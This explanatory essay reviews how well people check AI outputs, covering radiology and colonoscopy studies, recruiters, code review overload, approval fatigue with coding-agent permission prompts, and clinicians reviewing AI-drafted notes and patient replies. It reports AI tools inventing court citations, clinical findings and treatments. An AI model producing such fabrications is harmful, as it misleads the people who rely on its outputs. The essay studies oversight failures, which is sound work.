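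In colonoscopy, the image moves and a polyp may be visible for only a few seconds. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, had 21 people watch 29 recorded clips with and without AI boxes. The AI detected polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds, but the viewers took 2.90 seconds with the boxes and 2.97 without them. They also mistook normal tissue for a polyp in a median of six clips with the boxes and four without.

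Viewers' eyes travelled less when boxes were in use. In clips with only false marks, the median distance fell from 369 to 330 centimetres. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear and so could miss a polyp that the AI did not detect. The experiment could not show such a loss, because the typical viewer found 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the boxes.

Shorter eye movements are not necessarily a bad sign. In *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (2025), Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues analysed 158 colonoscopies by five experts. Their eyes moved more slowly in procedures where they found an adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous. They also spent more of their time looking at the bottom edge of the screen (13.7%, compared with about 9.6% in the other procedures).

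A randomised trial with 400 patients gives stronger evidence that where doctors look matters. According to AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients when eye-tracking feedback guided their gaze towards the edges, compared with 39.2% in the control group. If AI boxes keep doctors' eyes away from the edges, they could cause doctors to miss some adenomas. Recorded clips are a poor way to test this, as *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* notes, because in a real procedure the doctor also has to steer the instrument.

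### How the balance depends on the AI's miss rate

In July 2026, the journal *Radiology* published the full study by Taib and colleagues and, a week later, a study in which AI helped general radiologists find more cancers. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the human reader explains why the two results differ. The mix of cases may also explain much of the difference, since Taib and colleagues chose a set in which the AI had missed 35% of the cancers.

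Let m be the share of cancers that the AI misses, G the gain in sensitivity when it marks a cancer, and L the loss when it does not. Then

Net change in sensitivity = (1 − m)G − mL

Suppose that a correct mark raises sensitivity by 10 percentage points, an invented figure, and that a missing mark lowers it by the 32 points in the Taib study. For every 1,000 cancers:

| Share missed by the AI | Extra cancers found because of marks | Cancers lost because of missing marks | Net change |
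|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 16 | +79 |
| 10% | 90 | 32 | +58 |
| 24% | 76 | 77 | −1 |
| 35% | 65 | 112 | −47 |

Readers who react to the marks in the same way gain from the AI that misses 10% and lose from the one that misses 35%. They break even at a miss rate of G / (G + L), or about 24%, where G is the gain from a mark and L is the loss from a missing mark. If the true loss were 16 points instead of 32, the break-even rate would rise to about 38%.

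Actual miss rates depend on which cancers one counts. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an older version of one system gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Radiologists had not recalled the women with interval cancers, so a missing mark on those cancers usually makes little difference. A missing mark does more harm when the reader would have found the cancer alone. If the highest score counts as a mark, the AI misses about 6% to 13% of such cancers, well below the break-even point in the example.

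The loss may change as the software improves, however, because readers may trust a more accurate system more and then overlook a larger share of the cancers it misses.

### Results from screening programmes

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the best evidence on the net effect. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software marked suspicious regions and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores to two.

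Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the other group (73.8%), according to the counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do.

Interval cancers are the more important test here, because a cancer that a reader missed after seeing no mark would often show up as one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it had set out to do, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

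The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the additional cancers might not have caused symptoms within two years, or at all. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the gain is real because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

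MASAI tested the marks as part of a package, so we can't tell from it how much the marks alone contributed. Some readers may still have missed cancers because the AI had not marked them, but if so, other gains seem to have made up for it. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. England has since launched a larger trial that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

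The *Radiology* study of general radiologists, by Matthew McCabe and colleagues, covered more than 577,000 mammograms in the United States. With AI, general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, up from 3.76, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*. They also recalled 10.4% of women, up from 9.06%, or about 11 more recalls for each additional cancer found. The detection rate of breast imaging specialists did not change significantly.

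This evidence is weaker than MASAI's. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance* compares results from before AI was used (September 2021 to May 2022) with results from the AI period (August to December 2022). Other changes between the two periods could have affected the results. The researchers had no data on interval cancers or cancers that readers missed. McCabe works for DeepHealth, which sells the software.

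Besides marking images, the software triggered a review by a breast imaging expert when a radiologist did not recall a woman whose mammogram it had flagged as suspicious. Axente (2026), in the company announcement *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, calls this the Safeguard Review. Because the review depends on the AI's flag, it can catch a cancer that the radiologist dismissed but not one that the AI missed.

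Hiding the AI's result from radiologists prevents them from being reassured by a missing mark. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader that could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement outperformed ordinary double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, but the radiologists still do all the initial reading.

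## Why reliable systems are checked less and rare errors are missed more

A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. People check a reliable system less, and even those who check everything miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. For example, one editor may stop looking up the references in AI drafts, while another looks up every reference and still misses the one false entry in 200. A lighter workload might help the first editor, but it may do little for the second.

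### When checking is worth the time

Checking takes time, so it isn't always worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, q the chance that a check finds it, L the loss that finding it averts, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × q × L > c

Suppose checking a draft takes 2 minutes and finds half of the errors, and each error that gets through takes 60 minutes to fix. Checking then saves more time than it takes only if the AI makes an error in more than 2 / (0.5 × 60), or about 6.7%, of its drafts. A 2-minute check saves an average of 3 minutes if the error rate is 10%, but only 0.6 minutes if it is 2%.

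Complacency means checking less than the risk warrants, so someone who stops checking drafts with a 2% error rate is not complacent in this case. But if each error wastes 600 minutes, the threshold for checking falls to about 0.7%, and the same person should check every draft. The threshold rises when checks catch fewer errors. If a check finds only one error in ten, checking saves time only when more than a third of the drafts contain an error.

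People who try to follow this calculation can still get it wrong. They often estimate p from the errors they have noticed, and someone who rarely checks notices few errors. When p seems low, an occasional check can still be worthwhile to see whether it still is. An average error rate can also mislead. An AI that makes errors in 2% of letters overall may make them in 20% of unusual letters, which are worth checking even if the rest are not.

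The person who saves time by skipping a check may not be the one who suffers from a missed error. When a doctor skips a two-minute check, she saves two minutes, but any error she misses mostly harms the patient. Her decision may make sense for her and still be complacent if we count that harm.

### Experiments on monitoring

The early evidence on complacency comes from flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes.

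After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. High reliability alone does not explain this, because some of the people with constant reliability had a system that was constantly poor. Perhaps people get into the habit of checking less often when performance is steady, whether good or bad, while changes in performance keep prompting them to check.

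When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. They could evidently see the failures, so the problem arose when monitoring competed with other work. People neglected the steering while they checked the gauges, which under the rule is one reason to check less often. A low detection rate does not by itself prove complacency, because we would also need to know how often people should have checked, given their other tasks.

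Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this.

People may also become less attentive just from watching for a long time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Many laboratory studies have found this effect, but it may be weaker when the work matters to the person doing it. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite research suggesting that it may not occur when clinicians read mammograms, and attribute this to the motivation that comes from looking for signs of disease.

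Drivers of partly automated cars can crash into a hazard they are looking at. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. The researchers had explicitly explained the system's limits, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers concluded that drivers also have to understand that they need to act. Someone who has watched the car brake correctly for half an hour may expect it to do so again.

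An employer who only records whether staff open each AI output could overlook the same problem. The records might show that everyone opened every output, even if some staff were waiting for the system to deal with anything unusual.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI could even lead to worse decisions if people put in much less effort. In his model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good, and the AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The recruiter can follow the score without effort, or spend effort C examining the application and then certainly decide correctly. A correct decision is worth 1.

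If half of the candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

P(good | s) = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

where a measures how precise the AI is. The recruiter examines the application only if this chance lies between C and 1 − C. For example, with C = 0.2, she accepts a candidate without looking if the score makes the candidate more than 80% likely to be good. A more precise AI produces more scores near 0 and 1, so she examines fewer applications.

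With C = 0.2, the model gives these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Applications examined | Combined accuracy | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 82% | 39% | 95.7% | 0.88 |
| 94% | 12% | 97.8% | 0.95 |

As the AI improves, the combined accuracy of the recruiter and the AI falls and then rises again. But the recruiter's payoff rises throughout, because she values the effort she saves more than the accuracy she loses. An employer who cares only about accuracy would prefer the AI that is 65% accurate to the one that is 94% accurate. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right.

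Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 applications for a software job and had to choose the candidates who were good at mathematics. The applications came from people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could compare each decision with a real mathematics score. He randomly assigned each recruiter an almost perfect AI, an AI with 85% accuracy, one with 75% accuracy or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The main analysis leaves out the first 12 applications, which were for practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

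The table's figure for each AI is the average without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Almost perfect | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

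Recruiters clearly spent less time on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, but the evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker. The difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference in scores was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

Popular accounts tend to leave this out. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned its weaknesses and improved. But their advantage over recruiters without AI did not grow. It was 3.3 percentage points in the first 16 of the 32 applications and 3.1 points in the last 16.

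Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate would have done much better by accepting every recommendation. Instead, they often overrode it and were only about 74% accurate. Even recruiters who knew their AI was right more than 99% of the time made only about 85% of decisions correctly. The main problem in this experiment was therefore that recruiters rejected correct advice (under-reliance). More attention would help only if they could tell when the AI was wrong, and a typical application may have contained little to help them judge mathematical ability.

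Collins also notes that the instructions described the 85% AI slightly more favorably, so the wording may have affected how hard people worked. He expects the difference in time to hold up better than the difference in accuracy if someone repeats the experiment.

Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters followed the 85%-accurate AI about 74% of the time and the 75%-accurate AI about 53% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret. If a recruiter and an AI are each right in 75% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree in about 63% of cases. Agreement of 53% would mean that recruiters rejected roughly 95% of the weaker AI's wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe when they were right only 72% of the time without AI. Perhaps the measure counts something narrower than agreement.

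### More output than reviewers can read

AI also produces more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double code changes per engineer by using AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in) from January 2024 to April 2026.

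By April 2026, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 original pull requests:

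| Type of human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests, but about nine times as many as before went through without any human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who approved without comment may still have read the code and found nothing wrong.

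It is unclear whether the company was checking too little. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both might have increased if reviewers had been letting through many more serious defects. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

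The fall in human review looks more like overload than misplaced trust in AI-written code. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review. The company was unusually keen on AI and let its developers choose when to adopt it, so other companies may see a different pattern.

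### Approving the actions of coding agents

AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer can require approval many times an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require users' approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these requests with an automatic check as the default on several plans.

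Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone does not show that they are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 99% are safe, a careful user would approve about 99%.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The software blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that the automatic check works better, and long sessions may differ from short ones in other ways. Still, a drop this large fits the idea that people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones.

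Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. The rejection rate may also reflect the many reasons besides danger that people have for rejecting a plan, such as wanting a different design. People also have more reason to read plans than individual requests, since one decision about a plan can change everything the agent does next.

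The rule for checking shows why dismissing these requests can lose more time than it saves, even when most are harmless. Suppose reading a request properly takes 10 seconds and catches half of the dangerous commands, each of which would destroy 10 hours of work. Reading then saves time on average if more than one request in 1,800 is dangerous. If reading catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, it saves time only if more than about one request in 490 is dangerous. People who are bad at spotting dangerous commands therefore have less reason to look for them.

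### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

The recruiters and reviewers could choose how much effort to spend on each case. People in experiments on the prevalence effect must respond to every image, but they still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30% of targets, according to Kunar and colleagues. Other researchers have found the same effect in screening baggage, spotting driving hazards and reading medical images, including in clinical practice.

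Signal detection theory shows why this can happen even if people can tell bad cases from good ones equally well, with the same d′. They may only have raised their criterion, c, and so require more evidence before calling a case bad. If p is the share of cases that are bad, and a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the criterion that gives the lowest average cost is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d′

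The share of bad cases the person catches is then Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The share of good cases they wrongly call bad is Φ(−d′/2 − c).

For someone with a d′ of 2, the best criterion gives these results:

| Share of cases that are bad | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Bad cases caught | False alarms among good cases |
|---|---|---|---|
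| 50% | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | Equal | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | Equal | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 10 times | 58% | 4% |
| 2% | 49 times | 84% | 16% |

If misses and false alarms matter equally, the best strategy catches 84% of bad cases when half of all cases are bad, but only about 17% when 2% are bad, because it uses a stricter criterion for flagging a case. Among 1,000 cases, 20 of them bad, the stricter criterion would catch only three or four bad cases and raise about two false alarms. Someone who kept using the criterion that works best when half are bad would still catch 84% of the bad cases, or about 17, but would raise about 155 false alarms.

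A person who misses most rare errors may be responding sensibly to the consequences they face. But a missed error and a false alarm are rarely equally bad. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for flagging an error at a 2% error rate is the same as it would be at a 50% error rate if the two were equally bad. A person who becomes more reluctant to flag errors because they are rare, without allowing for this difference, will miss far too many.

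When targets are rare, people require more evidence before reporting one. Experiments support a large shift in this criterion, with little change in d′, the measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Making people respond more slowly did little to reduce misses, which suggests that haste is not the main cause.

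The prevalence effect also makes it hard to apply test-set results to ordinary work. Cancer is far rarer in routine screening than in the set Taib and colleagues used, so readers in routine screening would probably recall far fewer women and might miss more cancers, with or without AI.

AI marks can make rare targets even easier to miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes experiments in which correct marks helped people find rare cancers, but people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them. The same thing happened when the software displayed a message beside the image instead of marking it, so marks drawing people's eyes to the wrong place were not the only cause. People missed fewer cancers when the message was more definite and appeared only to warn of a possible cancer.

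### Whether motivation reduces the misses

If rare errors go unnoticed partly because people expect to find nothing, stronger motivation might help. Kunar and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with people who had no training in reading mammograms. In four, each person examined 500 mammograms, of which 20 (4%) contained a cancerous mass that the researchers had added. In the other experiment, people looked for a letter T among Ls, and targets were equally rare.

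In the first experiment, 60 people received false feedback or none. After each block, the researchers told one group that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than people without feedback and searched longer before deciding that there was no cancer. But they also raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not change significantly. The negative feedback seems to have made them more willing to say "cancer" without making them better at recognising it. Telling people that they were doing slightly better than average had no detectable effect on their errors.

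People who were told they were doing badly missed the fewest cancers, yet they rated their effort and motivation lowest. Self-reported motivation was therefore a poor guide to how many errors people caught.

The second experiment added false feedback about false alarms to try to reduce both kinds of error. Instead, people raised more false alarms and did not miss significantly fewer cancers. They had heard that both kinds of error were too common, but being more willing to say "cancer" reduces misses at the expense of more false alarms.

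In the next two experiments, some people were asked to sign a pledge to search as well as they could. Signers missed fewer letters and had a higher d′, but the pledge made no detectable difference with mammograms. Only the signers read a statement about the importance of finding rare targets, so we can't tell whether the signature or the statement helped with the letters. In the last experiment, people read either a neutral passage about breast screening or one that stressed how errors could harm patients and how the research could save lives. Those who read the more emotive passage missed fewer cancers, with no detectable increase in false alarms.

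This last result is encouraging but needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 people, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and professional readers already know why cancers matter. None of the experiments had a comparison group with common targets, so the passage may help people find targets in general rather than reduce the extra difficulty of finding rare ones. False feedback depends on deception, which would stop working once staff found out. Employers might have more success with seeded errors, which are mistakes they deliberately insert for people to find.

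### How many errors get through

When an AI makes fewer errors, users can catch a smaller share of them and still miss fewer overall. Suppose an AI makes an error in 10% of its outputs and users catch 70% of those errors. They miss 3 errors per 100 outputs. If a better AI makes errors in only 1% of its outputs and users catch 40% of them, they miss 0.6 per 100.

A fall in the catch rate from 70% to 40% could come partly from users checking less and partly from errors being rarer. For example, users might check 70% of outputs instead of 90%, and recognise 57% of the errors in the outputs they check instead of 78%. Even if users caught none of the better AI's errors, they would miss only 1 per 100 outputs, a third as many as before.

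The better AI's advantage disappears if the volume of work grows enough. With 500 outputs instead of 100, 3 of its errors go uncaught, as many as with the worse AI at the original volume. At the software company, where volume grew 3.1 times, the same error and catch rates would leave about 1.9 errors uncaught. If nobody caught any, the total would be 3.1, slightly more than the worse AI's 3.

The same number of errors may be acceptable if people get five times as much useful work in return, but it may not be if the remaining errors are more serious. Even if volume does not grow, the fall from 3 errors to 0.6 leaves total harm unchanged if each error does five times as much harm. Checking also becomes more worthwhile as the harm from each error rises. If an output has a 1% chance of error and a two-minute check finds half of the errors, the check is not worth doing when an error wastes one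 hour, but it is when an error wastes more than about seven hours.

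## Recognising errors in fluent text and realistic images

A user who checks an AI's output and looks at the right passage still has to recognise the error. How hard that is depends largely on where the evidence against the error lies. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "Take 5 mg once a day for ten days, and call us at once if you get a rash." An AI tool then writes up the instructions. Each of these invented drafts contains one error:

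| Kind of error | AI draft | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the output | "Take 5 mg once a day, morning and evening, for ten days. Call us at once if you get a rash." | The draft itself |
| Conflict with a source | "Take 50 mg once a day for ten days. Call us at once if you get a rash." | The doctor's words or the prescription |
| Omission | "Take 5 mg once a day for ten days." | The doctor's words, if the reader searches them for anything the draft leaves out |

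Careful reading is enough to find the contradiction but not the wrong dose, because "50 mg" reads just as well as "5 mg". To catch the wrong dose, the reader has to compare the draft with the source or know enough about the drug to find 50 mg odd. Finding the missing warning also requires checking the source, but nothing in the draft prompts the reader to do so.

The same error can therefore be obvious to one reader and undetectable to another. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written clinical notes, describes a speech recognition tool that wrote "ten minutes" when the instruction was to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day. An orthodontist would probably see at once that this was wrong, but a patient would have little reason to doubt it.

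Careless human writing often has spelling mistakes or clumsy sentences, which give readers a reason to be careful. AI drafts usually read smoothly whether or not they are accurate, so readers can infer little about their accuracy from the quality of the prose.

### Invented citations in court

A fabricated court decision looks like a real one, but a lawyer can usually expose it by searching for it in a legal database. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to verify a decision by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and relied on its answer instead of an independent source. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

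Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with invented material. It listed several hundred decisions by the end of 2025. Counts like this show that the problem extends beyond a few careless lawyers, but we cannot use them to work out how often it happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. A thousand known cases would be 1% of 100,000 such filings, but 0.01% of ten million.

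A filing also enters the database only after someone notices the problem and a court writes about it. The count can rise because more lawyers use AI, because they check less, or because judges have become more suspicious. The count leaves out every invented citation that a lawyer caught before filing, so it doesn't measure how well checking works. Topaz's screening of biomedical papers has a firmer basis because it covered a known number of papers, but it also leaves out invented references that authors removed before submission.

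### Draft replies to patients

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

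- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

A physician who knows the medicine can spot the typing error by reading the draft. Recognising that the vaccination advice is wrong requires knowing the current guidance. To catch the other two errors, the physician has to work out from the message what might be wrong with the patient, and then notice that the reply does not treat it as urgent.

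In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. All but one sent at least one reply that still contained an error. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited each draft but left its error in. A hospital that measured checking by how often staff edit drafts would count these as successful reviews.

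The study did not compare the AI drafts with drafts written by people, or with replies the physicians wrote from scratch. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft too. The study shows that their review was a poor safeguard in this test, but not that AI made them worse at spotting emergencies.

Doctors can also ignore drafts in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that staff in other pilots edited nearly all the drafts they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details can give physicians more editing to do. These findings suggest that doctors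 do not accept whatever the AI writes, but heavy editing is only weak evidence that they catch the serious errors, as Biro's experiment shows.

### Editing AI-written clinical notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which a clinician then reviews and signs. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. AI models proposed possible errors in the resulting 565 notes, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each one. At least one proposed error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

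Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still described the patient's rash under "physical examination". The clinician who made the call could recognise the error immediately. A colleague who read the note a year later might think a doctor had seen the rash, unless the note also made clear that the consultation was by telephone.

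The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The scribes also had no access to patients' records, which probably explains some of the invented names and dates. Excluding those names and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. No clinician edited the notes before the audit, so these figures describe the errors clinicians would have to catch rather than those that reach patients' records.

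Clinicians do correct factual details. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, analysed 713 edits that 73 clinicians made to 200 real notes. About 40% of the edits involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, while far fewer changed only the wording or tone. One edit changed a dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to 500 mg twice a day. "One pump" is strange enough for a clinician to notice without replaying the recording.

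But every note in the sample had at least one edit, so the study cannot show how often clinicians sign drafts unchanged. The researchers also did not compare the final notes with recordings of the consultations to see which errors remained. *From authoring to editing* identifies this as a general gap in the evidence, because most studies of AI scribes measure time saved and the burden on staff, not whether reviewers catch mistakes.

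In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the least experienced left it in.

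That is much better than the physicians did in Biro's experiment. However, these physicians had already written up the same patient by hand, so they may have remembered the patient's treatment. The result also concerns only one error.

Editing did not make the notes more accurate overall. Three other physicians rated the notes on a five-point scale without knowing how each was written. The unedited AI drafts scored slightly higher than the edited ones for completeness (4.34 vs. 4.23) and correctness (4.45 vs. 4.38). The edited notes were more concise, so the editing physicians may have cut useful details. Both versions scored higher than the handwritten notes for completeness and correctness, and AI assistance cut the median writing time from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

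Review can help much more when a draft contains many errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have caught so many because misheard words often make a sentence strange.

### Why omissions survive editing

A reader who checks every statement in an AI-written note against the recording can find everything the AI invented or changed but still miss what it left out. To find omissions, the reader has to check whether each important fact in the recording appears in the note. This takes much longer because a consultation contains far more words than its summary. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing a draft. Listening again to a 15-minute consultation would take more than three times as long.

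Instructions for AI reviewers can have the same weakness. A prompt printed in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tells the model to consider each item in the note whose wording differs from the transcript. A model that followed this literally would not consider a symptom that appears only in the transcript.

The clinician who saw the patient could in principle notice from memory that a detail is missing from the note, but remembering the detail may also make its absence harder to notice. If she remembers that the patient is allergic to penicillin, she can fully understand a note that omits the allergy, but the next doctor can't.

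She also has to decide whether a missing fact matters, since a good summary leaves out most of what people say. Song and colleagues found six omissions in the 50 AI drafts. Of the 36 notes that the six physicians wrote by hand for those cases, 21 left out the same item as the AI draft. These items may have been unimportant, or the AI and the physicians may have overlooked the same things. The researchers did not report whether the physicians added the missing items when they edited the drafts.

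These judgements make omissions hard to count. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in several earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, but only 23.1% in their own. Results were closer when counted by note instead of by error. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians who rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported an accidental omission in 18%. The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true share may have been higher.

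In a large set of notes that O'Kane and colleagues cite, omissions were less often serious than inventions. The AI left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and 16.7% of these omissions could have caused major harm. It invented 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and 44% of these inventions could have caused major harm. A reviewer with little time might therefore reasonably check the statements in the note first, then look for a few things whose omission would be dangerous, such as allergies.

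### A misplaced sentence in a radiology report

The experiment by Kates and colleagues is probably the closest test of inattentional blindness in reading, although it did not involve AI. Ninety physicians had three minutes to read each radiology report and write down any abnormalities. Some physicians' copies had a misplaced medical finding, "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light", between two sentences about bones and the spine. That line belongs in a record of an eye examination. The other physicians' copies had a *Doctor Who* quotation in the same place.

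Only 10 of the 46 physicians (22%) whose text included the eye examination reported it, compared with 33 of the 44 (75%) whose text included the quotation. Residents and senior physicians did not differ significantly. Members of the research team who knew a sentence had been inserted found it easily in a pilot test, so it was not hard to see.

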